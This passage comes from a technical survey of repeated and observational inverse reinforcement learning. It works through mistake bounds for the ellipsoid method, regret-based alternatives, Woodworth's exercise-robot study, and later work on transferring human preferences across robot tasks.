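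The proof requires the absolute values of each vector's entries to add up to at most 1. Occupancies already meet this condition, but features between −1 and 1 may not, so Amin and colleagues divide their feature vectors by d, the number of features. With ten features, every loss becomes ten times smaller, and a tolerance of 0.1 on the original scale becomes 0.01.

### One correction, one cut

The learner initially knows only that each entry of θ lies between −1 and 1. It encloses this cube of candidates in the smallest ball that contains it, which has radius √d. From then on it always keeps an ellipsoid that contains θ, and uses the centre c as its guess. In each task it proposes the best policy for c + R. (The published pseudocode leaves out R at this step, but the proof includes it.)

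If the person accepts the proposal, the ellipsoid stays as it is. After a mistake, the learner computes Δ = x* − x, the demonstrated vector minus the proposed one. It cuts the ellipsoid through the centre and keeps the half where

$$(\theta-c)^\top\Delta\ge 0.$$

It then finds the smallest ellipsoid around that half, whose centre is the next guess.

Here is an example of one cut with two features, a raised arm and kneeling. The first region is a disc of radius 1.414 around (0, 0). The person's true weight on a raised arm is −0.55. The task is to sort jars at either the high shelf, with feature vector (1, 0), or the counter, with (0, 0). The task reward is 0.3 higher at the shelf.

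The learner guesses that the person doesn't mind raising an arm, so it proposes the shelf. For the person, the shelf is worth 0.3 − 0.55 = −0.25 and the counter is worth 0. The shortfall of 0.25 exceeds the tolerance of 0.1, so the proposal is a mistake, and the person demonstrates the counter. Δ = (−1, 0), so the learner keeps the half of the disc where the arm weight is at most 0. The smallest ellipse around that half has its centre at (−0.471, 0). It extends 0.943 from the centre in the arm direction and 1.633 in the kneeling direction, and its area is 77% of the disc's.

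The ellipse now extends further in the kneeling direction than the disc did, although the correction had nothing to do with kneeling. This happens because any ellipse that contains the half-disc also contains points outside it. The cut also wastes information. The person objected to a loss of more than 0.1, which implies an arm weight below −0.4, but the algorithm uses only the fact that the weight is below 0.

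Suppose the next task favours the shelf by 0.5. With its guess of −0.471, the learner calculates that the shelf is worth 0.029, so it proposes the shelf again. The shelf is actually worth −0.05 to the person, who accepts it because a loss of 0.05 is within the tolerance. The learner keeps its inaccurate guess and still has no information about kneeling.

### Why the mistakes run out

After a mistake, the learner can combine two facts. The demonstration beats the proposal by more than ε on the person's reward, and the proposal is at least as good as the demonstration on the learner's guess:

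$$(\theta+R)^\top\Delta>\epsilon,\qquad (c+R)^\top\Delta\le 0.$$

Subtracting them gives

$$(\theta-c)^\top\Delta>\epsilon.$$

The task reward has cancelled, so the argument holds for any task rewards nature sets. The true θ is always on the side the learner keeps, away from the edge.

By a standard lemma about ellipsoids, each cut multiplies the volume by at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$. For d = 2 this bound is 0.847, somewhat weaker than the 0.770 in the example. For d = 10 it is 0.956, so each mistake removes at least 4.4% of the volume.

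The volume can't shrink forever, because candidates close to θ are never removed. If a cut removes a candidate θ′, then (θ′ − c)·Δ is negative, so (θ − θ′)·Δ is more than ε. The absolute values of Δ's entries add up to at most 2, so θ and θ′ differ by more than ε/2 in at least one entry. Every candidate in the cube that is within ε/2 of θ in all entries therefore stays. Even if θ is at a corner of the cube, these candidates include a ball of radius ε/4.

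So the region starts as a ball of radius √d and never becomes smaller in volume than a ball of radius ε/4. Comparing the two volumes gives Theorem 2, a limit on the number of mistakes M:

$$M\le 2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}.$$

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 220 × 4.84, or about 1,065 mistakes. If the ten features must be rescaled as described above, it is about 1,571. With one unknown per state in the 100-state kitchen, it is about 119,000, so using a short list of features greatly lowers the limit.

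### Tasks that force mistakes

When the learner chooses the tasks, as in Theorem 1, it can test every state at once. Theorem 3 shows that nature can prevent this by testing one feature at a time.

Suppose nature draws each entry of θ at random between −1 and 1. Each task offers a choice between doing nothing, which has a feature vector of zeros, and an option that has only feature j. The learner must decide whether θ + R is positive for that feature. In the first phase, R is 0 and nature presents the d features one by one. The learner can only guess, so it is wrong about half the time.

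Whatever the learner guesses, the answer roughly halves the interval that could contain that entry of θ. In the next phase, nature chooses R so that zero falls in the middle of the remaining interval, and the learner must guess again. This continues until the intervals are about as small as ε, when the loss from a wrong guess is too small to count as a mistake. There are about log₂(1/ε) phases with about d/2 mistakes in each, so any algorithm makes on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. Amin and colleagues also build these choices into MDPs with d + 1 states and two actions, so the result isn't limited to the simplified setting.

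The proof guarantees d/4 mistakes in each of ⌊log₂(2/(5ε))⌋ phases, which is only 5 mistakes for d = 10 and ε = 0.1. This is far below the upper bound of 1,065. The lower bound also grows with d, while the upper bound grows with d².

### Learning from single runs

So far, the person has demonstrated a whole policy by giving its exact occupancies. A real person can only show one run at a time, and sees only one run of the robot's policy. A good policy can have an unlucky run, so the person can't judge the policy from the total reward of one run. Amin and colleagues have the person check each action instead. An action counts as a mistake if taking it and then behaving perfectly would earn over ε less than behaving perfectly from the start.

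The person then has to demonstrate from the state where the learner made the mistake, because starting the task again could mislead the learner. Suppose that a cupboard is locked half the time, that opening it earns most of the reward, and that the robot makes its mistakes while unloading it. The person then sees mistakes only when the cupboard is open. If the person starts again, the cupboard may be locked, so even perfect behaviour could earn less on average than the robot's flawed runs did. A demonstration with a locked cupboard also doesn't show how to unload it. Starting from the state of the mistake avoids both problems. It also fits the earlier proof, because nature may choose any starting state, and a policy that begins with a bad action is a bad policy from that state.

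A single demonstration is a random sample, so cutting the ellipsoid after an unusual one could exclude the true θ. The learner therefore keeps its guess fixed until it has made n mistakes, then averages the demonstrations and the corresponding occupancies of its own policy, and makes one cut from these averages.

Theorem 5 gives formulas for the length H of each demonstration and the batch size n, where δ is the allowed chance of failure:

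$$H=\left\lceil\frac{\log(12/\epsilon)}{1-\gamma}\right\rceil,\qquad n=\left\lceil\frac{1}{32\epsilon^2}\log\frac{4d(d+1)\log(6\sqrt d/\epsilon)}{\delta}\right\rceil.$$

For d = 10, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, these give 48 steps and batches of 34. The 48 steps are enough because all later steps together have a weight of 0.9⁴⁸, or about 0.006. Leaving them out can change the comparison by at most 0.013, and the proof allows 0.033.

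The batch size looks like a slip. The proof uses Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a sum of random errors is likely to drift. It allows errors of up to 4 in each demonstration and requires their average to be within ε/3, which takes

$$n\ge\frac{288}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta'},$$

where δ′ is the chance of failure allowed for each batch. With the same numbers, that is about 313,000 demonstrations per batch. Sharper inequalities reduce this to about 78,000, but not to anything near 34. In the worst case, the average of 34 demonstrations has a standard error of about 0.34, ten times what the proof allows. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, adapted the method to people whose reward depends on known circumstances, such as a patient's age, and their batch formula has a factor of 512 in the numerator where the original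 has 32 in the denominator.

The correction changes only constants, so the stated order of growth, d²/ε² apart from logarithms, still holds. The constants matter in practice, though, because the proof allows up to about 1,300 cuts, and with batches of 313,000 the guarantee allows up to some 400 million mistakes. Belogolovsky and colleagues found that the ellipsoid method loses its main advantage once it has to learn from sampled runs. In that setting, their gradient-based methods need a similar amount of data as the tolerance shrinks, cope better with many features, and don't need anyone to judge the learner's proposals.

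### What the person has to do

The limit of 1,065 mistakes assumes that the person examines every proposal and objects exactly when the loss exceeds ε. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable, because the person only has to say yes or no, and a shortfall that the person doesn't notice arguably isn't a mistake. (The designers of the observational version disagreed.)

The demonstrations don't have to be perfect, but the proof requires each one to beat the proposal by more than ε. If the person objects to a smaller loss, the cut still keeps θ but may remove candidates close to it, so the limit on mistakes no longer holds. If the person rejects a good proposal and demonstrates something worse, the cut can remove θ itself, and the algorithm cannot detect and undo the error.

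The person's preference also has to stay the same, although Belogolovsky and colleagues allow it to vary slightly from one demonstration to the next. With ten features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, each weight, on a scale from −1 to 1, can move by at most 0.000125.

The guarantee doesn't cover when the mistakes happen. The learner could perform well for ten years and then make a mistake in the first task that involves kneeling. By Proposition 2, if no possible task could cause another mistake, the learner's guess c is within ε of θ in every entry. To see why, suppose c is off by more than ε for kneeling. Nature can set R = −c, which makes every option look equally good to the learner, and offer a choice between kneeling and doing nothing. If the learner breaks the tie the wrong way, it loses more than ε. But nature may never set the tasks that would cause the remaining mistakes, so a long period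 without mistakes doesn't show that the person can safely stop checking.

A loss slightly above ε also counts the same as one many times larger, and losses small enough for the person to accept don't count at all. A robot that loses 0.05 in each of 10,000 tasks makes no mistakes at a tolerance of 0.1, but its losses total 500.

### Can a better algorithm close the gap?

Researchers have studied nearly the same problem under the name *online inverse linear optimisation*, and *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (2021) uses another name for it. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) takes navigation apps as its example. The app recommends a route, sees which route the user takes, and learns from this how the user weighs travel time, traffic and turns. This setting has no separate task reward, but a known task reward R would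 cancel as it does in the proof of Theorem 2. A more important difference is that the learner sees the person's choice after every recommendation, including the good ones.

For the number of mistakes, an idea from 1965 already removes the extra factor of d. Instead of enclosing the remaining candidates in an ellipsoid, the learner keeps the exact region and cuts it through its centre of gravity. By a theorem of Grünbaum's, which Gollapudi and colleagues also use, every such cut removes at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37%, in any number of dimensions. With this figure in place of the ellipsoid's 4.4%, the rest of the proof of Theorem 2 gives

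$$M\le 2.2\,d\,\log\frac{4}{\epsilon},$$

or about 80 mistakes for d = 10 and ε = 0.1. This grows in the same way as the lower bound, so the d² in Theorem 2 comes from the ellipsoids and not from the problem itself.

*Convex Optimization* (2014) describes computing the centre of gravity as a very hard problem in general. A random walk through the region can find an approximate centre, and *Saddle-Point Problems with a Low-Dimensional Block Do Not Need Accurate Inner Solves* (2026) notes that cuts through it still remove a constant share of the volume with high probability. An ellipsoid is much simpler to update because the next one has an explicit formula, as *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) points out.

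Dewasurendra (2026) reached the same order of growth with a weighted vote in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*. The learner lists a fine grid of candidate preferences, each of which accepts an option if it is nearly the best by that candidate's standard, and picks the option with the most weighted votes. After seeing the person's choice, the learner deletes the candidates that rejected it and doubles the weight of those that accepted it but rejected the learner's choice. The weight of a candidate close to the true θ doubles at every serious mistake, but the total weight never increases, so the learner can't make many serious mistakes.

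For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this gives at most 64 mistakes, but the grid needs about 10¹⁸ candidates. The winning option also may not be best for any single θ, so the learner may have no estimate of the person's preference to show a clinician.

The table applies each method's guarantee to repeated IRL, using the scaling of Amin and colleagues and assuming exact demonstrations. The "variable steps" row comes from a limit on total loss, explained below.

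| Method | d = 10, ε = 0.1 | d = 100, ε = 0.1 | d = 10, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid, at most | 1,065 | 121,000 | 2,078 |
| Centre of gravity, at most | 80 | 804 | 180 |
| Weighted vote, at most | 64 | 604 | 130 |
| Variable steps, at most | 1,275 | 12,750 | 127,500 |
| Any method, at least | 5 | 50 | 20 |

### Limits on the total loss

Most recent work bounds the total loss, called regret, instead of the number of mistakes. Regret includes the small losses that repeated IRL ignores. In this work, the person must show their choice after every task but no longer has to judge the learner's proposals.

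Gollapudi and colleagues gave a limit of order d log T for T tasks, and *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) achieved the same growth with much less computation. Both limits grow slowly as the number of tasks increases. In August 2026, Dewasurendra's vote gave a limit of order d that holds for any number of tasks. A month later, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) matched it in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, using a fast method that keeps an explicit estimate of θ. An AI system called Cogentic found their main result from a single prompt. Their proof also allows the person to choose imperfectly, as long as the person chooses at least as well as the learner.

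The same month, Sakaue's *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) reduced the order to √d, which is the best possible when θ and the options are vectors of length at most 1. To see why, suppose each entry of θ is 1/√d or −1/√d at random, and each of d tasks offers a choice between a different feature and its opposite. The learner guesses wrong half the time, losing 2/√d each time, so its expected loss over the d tasks is √d.

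Sakaue's algorithm was not known to run in polynomial time. In October, Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, achieved a bound of the same order with a fast method that uses no randomness. After each correction, the learner moves its estimate a long way in directions it has rarely explored and a short way in familiar ones. Once the estimate has moved far enough from where it was at an earlier correction, the learner stops counting that correction when it judges which directions are familiar.

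In repeated IRL, θ can have length √d, so Gupta and colleagues' limit becomes 12.75d. With ten unknowns, the person loses at most 127.5 in total over any number of tasks. Uncorrected losses of 0.05 per task would reach that total after 2,550 tasks. Dividing the limit by ε gives the mistake counts in the table. These counts are lower than the ellipsoid method's when there are many features and the tolerance is loose, but much higher when the tolerance is tight.

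A learner's total loss can be finite even if it never stops making mistakes, because the mistakes can get ever smaller. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) proved that the learner eventually stops making mistakes altogether if each option is described by whole numbers within a fixed range, such as how many times someone lifts an arm, and the person always has a single best choice. Discounted occupancies are usually fractions, so the result doesn't directly apply to repeated IRL.

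## What if the robot only watches and does not know how much each task matters?

Repeated IRL relies on a person to check the robot's proposals and demonstrate something better whenever one falls short. Woodworth and colleagues doubted that home-care patients, the users they had in mind, could do this.

Woodworth's thesis explains that, to correct the robot, the person would have to notice that an action was slightly worse than the best one. They would then have to return the room to the state in which the robot went wrong, as the robot's software represents that state, and demonstrate the best way to continue. Sometimes no patient could do this. For example, if a therapist has asked the robot to teach a patient a new exercise, the patient can't show the robot how it should have taught.

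The robot's body also differs from the person's, so the robot may be unable to copy what the person demonstrates, and the person may not know the best action for a machine on wheels. According to the thesis, this problem is especially serious in occupational therapy, where much depends on the exact mechanics of a person's body.

The last objection is that a robot can know exactly what counts as completing a set of neck stretches without knowing whether this person is motivated enough to give up a comfortable position to do them. Repeated IRL gives every task reward a weight of one for every person.

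Observational repeated IRL (ORIRL) therefore drops both the corrections and the fixed weights. From the person's behaviour and the direction of each task reward, the learner has to infer θ and every weight k in the reward for task i,

$$\omega_i=\theta+k_iR_i.$$

Woodworth calls this setting strictly harder than repeated IRL, because the learner must infer more from less information, and it has no mistake bound. In repeated IRL, the learner receives a correction exactly when its guess has led to a noticeable loss. A person going about their day may never do anything that reveals a bad guess.

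Watching doesn't fully solve the problem of different bodies either, because the robot eventually has to act on θ. The feature "arm above shoulder height" has to refer to the person's arm, or the robot would keep its own arm low and the person would still have to reach for the plates.

### Two choices that fixed weights can't explain

Suppose someone's lasting preference concerns only standing, and θ is what a standing exercise is worth to them. On Monday, a therapist advises a neck stretch, done lying down. The task reward is 1 for the neck stretch and 0 for anything else. The person does a standing exercise instead, so

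$$\theta\ge k_1.$$

On Tuesday, the therapist advises a back exercise, also done lying down, with a task reward of 0.8. This time the person follows the advice and passes up the standing exercise, so

$$\theta\le 0.8\,k_2.$$

If both weights are 1, θ has to be at least 1 and at most 0.8, which is impossible. A learner with fixed weights could only conclude that the person made a mistake on one of the two days. If the weights can vary, both inequalities can hold. For example, they hold when θ = 0.5, k₁ = 0.3 and k₂ = 1, which describes a person who likes to stand, cares about their back and doesn't care much about their neck. The inequalities also imply that k₂ is at least 1.25 times k₁, so the learner also learns something about the person's motivation.

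However, the learner can no longer determine the scale of θ. If we double all three numbers, to θ = 1, k₁ = 0.6 and k₂ = 2, both inequalities still hold. Any other positive multiple works too, in any number of tasks, because multiplying a whole reward by a positive number never changes which policy is best. In repeated IRL the task reward served as a unit, but here it can't, so the learner can infer only ratios, such as how much back exercise this person would give up to stand.

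If the person's behaviour is soft-optimal, the learner can measure θ relative to the randomness of the person's choices. With a unit entropy bonus, the person would choose to stand on Monday about 55% of the time under the original numbers and about 60% under the doubled ones. But if the learner doesn't know how random the person's choices are, it again can't detect the doubling.

### Choosing one answer

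Many combinations of θ and k fit the demonstrations, so ORIRL needs a rule for picking one. Woodworth and colleagues adapted a maximum-margin method that Ratliff and colleagues published in 2006. The method is easiest to understand with a single task first.

The learner observes the feature expectations μ(π\*) of the person's policy π\*. It looks for reward weights ω under which no other policy π scores higher:

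$$\omega^\top\mu(\pi^\star)\ge\omega^\top\mu(\pi)\quad\text{for every }\pi.$$

We can't usefully choose among the weights that satisfy this by taking the shortest vector, the one with the smallest sum of squares. That vector is always zero, which describes a person who doesn't care about anything.

The margin solves this problem. The person's policy π\* must now score higher than any other policy π by an amount m(π\*, π) that grows with the difference between the two. A routine with one exercise swapped may be almost as good as the one the person chose, but a completely different routine should be clearly worse. Zero weights don't meet this requirement because they give every policy the same score.

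People also make poor choices, so there may be no weights that satisfy every inequality. A slack variable ξ lets the person's policy fall short of its margin, with a penalty of C per unit of shortfall.

For several tasks, Woodworth and colleagues replace ω with θ + kᵢRᵢ, give each task its own slack and penalise only the length of θ. They also pull every task weight towards a positive constant d, with strength B. The full problem is

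$$\min_{\theta,\,k,\,\xi}\;\|\theta\|^2+B\sum_i(k_i-d)^2+C\sum_i\xi_i$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad(\theta+k_iR_i)^\top\big(\mu(\pi_i^\star)-\mu(\pi)\big)\ge m(\pi_i^\star,\pi)-\xi_i\quad\text{for every task }i\text{ and policy }\pi.$$

In the thesis, d is 1. A positive constant makes sense if people generally want to reach their goals, and Woodworth assumes that a patient would meet a therapist's goal if doing so were no harder than not doing so. But the formula also allows a negative weight, which would describe someone whom the advice discourages.

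This is a convex quadratic programme, which means that the quantity to minimise contains only squares and linear terms, and that the constraints are linear. The term kᵢRᵢ is linear because the learner knows Rᵢ, leaving only kᵢ unknown. A solver can't get stuck in a false minimum, and there is exactly one best value for θ and for each weight.

### One policy at a time

The programme has one constraint for every policy in every task, which is far too many to write down. If people choose from 16 exercises, a session of five exercises can go in over a million ways. Woodworth and colleagues generate the constraints as they go, as Abbeel and Ng did:

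1. Solve the programme with the constraints collected so far.
2. In each task, plan the policy that violates its constraint most under the current estimate.
3. Add the constraints for those policies and solve again, until there are no violations.

The second step is ordinary planning if the margin is a sum over the policy's time steps, because the planner can then treat it as extra reward.

In the standing example, suppose the margin is 0.2, B and d are 1, and C is 10. With no constraints, the solution is θ = 0 with both weights equal to 1. According to this estimate, the person should have done the neck stretch on Monday, so the learner adds the constraint θ ≥ k₁ + 0.2. The new solution is θ = 0.6, k₁ = 0.4 and k₂ = 1. Tuesday's choice already meets its margin, because 0.8 exceeds 0.6 by 0.2, so the learner stops.

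The person's behaviour supplies only the comparisons between policies. The designer supplies everything else, and the answer depends on it a great deal:

| Change to the settings | θ | k₁ (neck) | k₂ (back) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Pull the weights towards 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 2.00 |
| Pull ten times as hard (B = 10) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| Write the neck reward as 10 instead of 1 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 1.00 |
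| Make slack cheap (C = 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

With cheap slack, the solution treats Monday's choice as a mistake. All the other solutions explain both choices.

Writing the neck reward as 10 changes only the units, but it affects the learner because the learner pulls k₁ towards 1 in whatever units the designer used. A learner given only the direction of R shouldn't depend on units. So the pull relies on an assumption about magnitudes, and it is reasonable only if the designer has written all the task rewards on a comparable scale.

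### Liking the exercise or following the advice

So far, θ has ignored neck stretches. Suppose the person also has a lasting preference about them, θ_neck. On Monday, when the therapist recommends neck stretches, one is worth θ_neck + k₁. If that sum is 0.3, the person may

- be indifferent to neck stretches and follow the advice a little (0 and 0.3),
- enjoy them and ignore the advice (0.3 and 0), or
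- dislike them but take the advice seriously (−0.7 and 1).

A therapist would want to know which it is, because there is little point in rewording advice that the patient ignores.

The learner needs a session like Tuesday's, where neck stretches are available but the advice is about something else, because more sessions with neck advice wouldn't help. In that session, a neck stretch is worth θ_neck alone, which is 0, 0.3 or −0.7.

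More generally, knowing the reward directions prevents the learner from moving an arbitrary vector from the task rewards into θ. That vector would have to lie along both R₁ and R₂, which is impossible if the two tasks reward different things. If ideal data let the learner infer the total reward in each task up to a positive factor, then two tasks determine θ, k₁ and k₂ up to one common factor, provided that θ isn't a linear combination of R₁ and R₂. In the example, the learner can use standing to compare the scales of the two total rewards because neither task rewards it. If the person cared only about necks and backs, the learner would need at least a third task.

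### The exercise study

Woodworth and colleagues tried the method on exercises that help office workers avoid repetitive strain injuries. They chose this setting because patients often follow a clinician's advice only partly or for a short time. The participants were three women and one man, aged 20 to 24, mostly students who spent much of the day sitting at a computer. Each had about two sessions a day from Monday to Friday, for a total of about forty sessions across the group.

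At the start of a session, a wheeled robot with a screen showed the participant advice from a licensed physical therapist. The therapist had written six sets of advice for problems such as rounded shoulders, irritated wrists and stiff big toes. The researchers assigned these sets at random by day and participant. The participant then chose from 16 exercises, with a standing and a non-standing version for each of eight body parts, and did each chosen exercise for as long as they liked. The robot offered a break after five minutes of exercise and ended the session after ten. No experimenter was present, and the researchers encouraged participants to do whatever they wanted regardless of the advice.

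The learner treated each set of advice as a task. The task reward was positive for completing the recommended exercises and zero for everything else, so k measured how much the participant cared about following that advice. The robot gave instructions and encouragement but didn't adapt to what the learner inferred. The study therefore tested the inference but not whether using it would make a robot more helpful.

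The features described each exercise by its muscle group, its duration and whether the person stood. Other features recorded how often the person had used each position and muscle group so far in the session, the squares of these counts, the products of successive counts, and the total time. The squares can express a taste for variety. For example, with a weight of 1 on the number of back exercises and −0.3 on its square, the total is 0.7 after one back exercise, 0.8 after two and 0.3 after three, so a third isn't worth doing. The researchers didn't tell the learner that people like variety, so it had to infer this from their choices.

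Counting the squares and products entry by entry gives about 40 features, plus the duration categories. The learner had to infer a weight for each of them, as well as the task weights, from about ten sessions per person. Each participant saw each set of advice fewer than twice on average, so the penalties in the programme probably determined a good part of θ.

### What the results show

Nobody knew the participants' true preferences, so the researchers couldn't check θ directly. They used three other measures.

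Woodworth and colleagues fitted the model to a person's first n sessions and predicted the time features of the next one. The squared error fell as n grew, with diminishing returns. This is the best evidence in the study, because it tests the model on sessions that weren't used to fit it. But the robot ended sessions after ten minutes, so always predicting ten minutes might have worked well too. Woodworth and colleagues don't report the error of that prediction.

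The distance between θ and its final value, measured after each iteration, changed quickly at first and only slightly after the sixth. The computation therefore settles quickly, but it could settle just as quickly on a wrong answer. In the standing example, the learner stops after adding a single constraint, at a θ that depends on the designer's settings.

**Probability of the person's choices.** They assumed that a person in state s picks action a with probability

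$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\alpha Q(s,a')}},$$

where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, and α controls how consistent the person is. The error score is the negative logarithm of the probability of the choices that the person actually made. It fell sharply after the first iteration and then improved more slowly. The paper doesn't mention setting aside any sessions for this measure, so the score may only show that the inferred rewards fit the choices from which the learner inferred them.

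The study compares ORIRL only with its own first iteration, which used a random policy. A diagram in Woodworth's thesis contrasts ORIRL with a naive algorithm that starts afresh in every task, but it is an illustration and presents no data. The most useful comparison would have been with the same programme with all the weights fixed at one, because ORIRL's model differs from that of Amin and colleagues in having free weights. Another useful comparison would have been with a single reward that covers all the sessions and ignores the advice.

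Woodworth and colleagues mention one inferred preference, a participant's liking for standing and for back exercises. A therapist might find this useful, but just counting the participant's choices could have revealed it too.

All the tasks also used the same exercise menu, so the study didn't test whether a preference inferred during exercise carries over to cooking. When rewards may depend on actions, observing new goals under the same dynamics can't remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, so a θ that predicted exercise sessions perfectly could still be wrong for cooking.

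The study shows that the method runs on real people's choices and that some of its predictions improve with more data. It doesn't show that the inferred θ was right or that learning the task weights helped.

### How much a baseline can change the picture

A related experiment shows why a random policy is a weak baseline. In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021) asked 19 students to assemble a small object in six steps and a model aeroplane in 17. The students could choose the order of the steps, within limits. The learner used each person's order in the short task to infer how much they cared about six features, such as keeping the same tool or leaving strenuous steps until the end. It then used these weights to predict the person's next step on the aeroplane.

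| Prediction method | Steps predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Weights learned from the short task | 86.6% |
| Random weights on the same features | 82.8% |
| Random choice among the possible steps | 54.3% |

The method gained 32 percentage points over random choices, but random weights already gained 28.5, so most of the improvement came from the features and the structure of the task. Less than 4 points came from what the learner had found out about the person. That gain was statistically significant, and it mattered more at the start, when people had the most freedom. The learner predicted the first step correctly for 11 of the 19 people (58%), compared with 33% by chance. In the exercise study, the improvement over a random policy may also come more from the features than from θ.

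In *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues, 2023), the same group later corrected the transferred weights during the new task. In simulations with 20 artificial users, when users' preferences stayed the same, accuracy was 73% starting from transferred weights and 69% starting from random ones. When users' preferences had reversed, transferred weights gave 62% accuracy without corrections and 69% with them.

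Another advantage of assembly tasks is that they make the task weight irrelevant. Everyone has to finish the aeroplane, so every permitted order earns the same task reward. The term kᵢRᵢ then cancels from every comparison, and the order a person chooses depends only on θ. In the exercise study, people could ignore the goal, so their choices depended on both θ and k. A designer could therefore use assembly tasks to learn θ up to scale, then use θ to measure how much the person cares about goals they are free to ignore.

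An algorithm can also choose the task. Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences*, group all possible preference weights by the behaviour they would produce in a candidate task. If everyone would behave alike, there is only one group, and watching the task gives no information about preferences. Two equally large groups give one bit of information, and a larger number of equal groups gives more.

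They also propose a less demanding score, which measures how often weights that produce the same behaviour in the short task also do so in the target task. In their example, a traveller who weights time at 0.8 and money at 0.2 takes the same route through a small map as one who weights them at 0.8 and 0.9. The learner doesn't need to tell these two apart if they would also take the same route through the large map. In studies with 22 people online and 19 in person, short tasks that scored highly on either measure led to better predictions. For some target tasks, choosing by the less demanding score gave shorter tasks that worked about as well. An exercise robot could use the same idea to decide which advice to show next.

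### What the learner still has to know

ORIRL needs to know which task the person is doing, which was easy in the exercise study because the robot itself displayed the advice.

The method also needs someone to write down the right features. In the aeroplane study, one participant left the propeller hub until the end, apparently because they feared the propellers would break during the other steps. No feature described fragility, so the learner predicted the wrong step. Missing features can also distort θ. If someone chooses standing exercises because they dislike lying on the floor, a learner with no feature for the floor will infer that they like standing, and may then predict that they would rather stand than sit in a chair.

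The task reward R has to get the relative value of outcomes right, because k only scales R. Suppose the advice rewards neck and shoulder exercises equally, but the person cares only about the neck. No value of k can represent this. The closest fit may include a dislike of shoulder exercises in θ, and the robot would then apply this dislike, which the person doesn't have, to every other task.

Even knowing θ exactly isn't enough to predict what someone will do in a new task, because the new task has its own weight. Suppose the therapist recommends a seated wrist exercise with a task reward of 0.7. If the robot assumes a weight of 1, it will predict that the person does the wrist exercise when θ = 0.5 and stands when θ = 1. These are the values of θ before and after the doubling, and the earlier choices are consistent with both. The robot has to guess how much the person cares about the wrist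 exercise or watch them choose at least once.

Woodworth and colleagues suggest that a neural network could learn the features, though this would take much more data than they had. They also suggest starting from an average user, so that the learner has to infer only how each person differs from that average. The average could also help with new tasks if it included how much people typically care about each kind of goal.

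### Work since 2018

Only one later work appears to respond directly to ORIRL. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* objects that ORIRL still requires known task rewards and a finite list of states and actions. It then turns the model around. Several people do the same task, each in their own style, and the reward of person i is

$$R^{(i)}=R^{(0)}+\alpha_i\tilde R^{(i)}.$$

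The shared part R⁽⁰⁾ is now the task, and the weighted part is the personal strategy. Nobody has to write down the task reward, because the learner extracts it from what the different styles have in common by penalising differences between each person's total reward and the shared one. The approach relies on everyone putting the task ahead of their style, as tennis players do when they all want to win but play differently, so it doesn't suit people who skip the neck stretch. It also infers what different people share within one task, whereas ORIRL infers what one person keeps across tasks.

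Glazer and colleagues infer a reward shared across tasks, but they go back to known task rewards with a weight of one. No later method appears to combine pure observation, a shared preference and unknown task weights.

Some recent personal assistants ask people about their preferences instead. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system in which a language model searches example requests for attributes where the user's preference is still unknown, such as the temperature of a drink. The model asks the user about them and turns the answers into written rules, such as that drinks should always be cold. CLIPR considers asking more questions if its accuracy drops unexpectedly, and it adopts a revised rule only if the revision does at least as well as the old one on the decisions since the last update.

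On three sets of ambiguous requests, CLIPR picked the user's preferred action 83%, 48% and 67% of the time, compared with 83%, 44% and 60% for the best of eight baselines on each set. In a 30-person study, participants found that CLIPR took less effort than a method that constantly asks for feedback. CLIPR still needs the user to accept or reject each decision, which is close to what Woodworth objected to in repeated IRL, although a glass of iced tea is much easier to judge than a robot's policy.

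CLIPR also avoids task weights, because it uses preferences only to choose between actions that already fulfil the request. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised robot arms, defines the problem in the same way. The robot has to complete the task, and the user's preference determines how. It explicitly excludes inferring preferences from past interactions.

*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) comes somewhat closer to ORIRL, because it carries preferences from some tasks to others. A robot learns to recognise a fixed list of named preferences from labelled demonstrations, then labels the demonstrations of a new task by itself. The researchers tested this with five kinds of preference in simulation and two transfers between tasks on real robots. Someone must still name the preferences and label the original demonstrations, so the method wouldn't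 discover an unlisted preference, such as one caused by a sore shoulder.

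## What can be learned with less information about the tasks?

Observational repeated IRL still requires someone to specify the direction of every task reward. A robot new to a household won't have these directions. Without them, adding any vector to θ and subtracting it from every Rᵢ leaves the total weights in each task, ωᵢ = θ + Rᵢ, unchanged. The learner therefore needs an extra assumption to choose one split.

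The most common assumption is that a person's total rewards in different tasks are similar. The simplest way to apply it is to penalise the squared differences between each total and θ, and choose the θ with the smallest penalty. For n tasks, that is the average:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i=\theta+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i.$$

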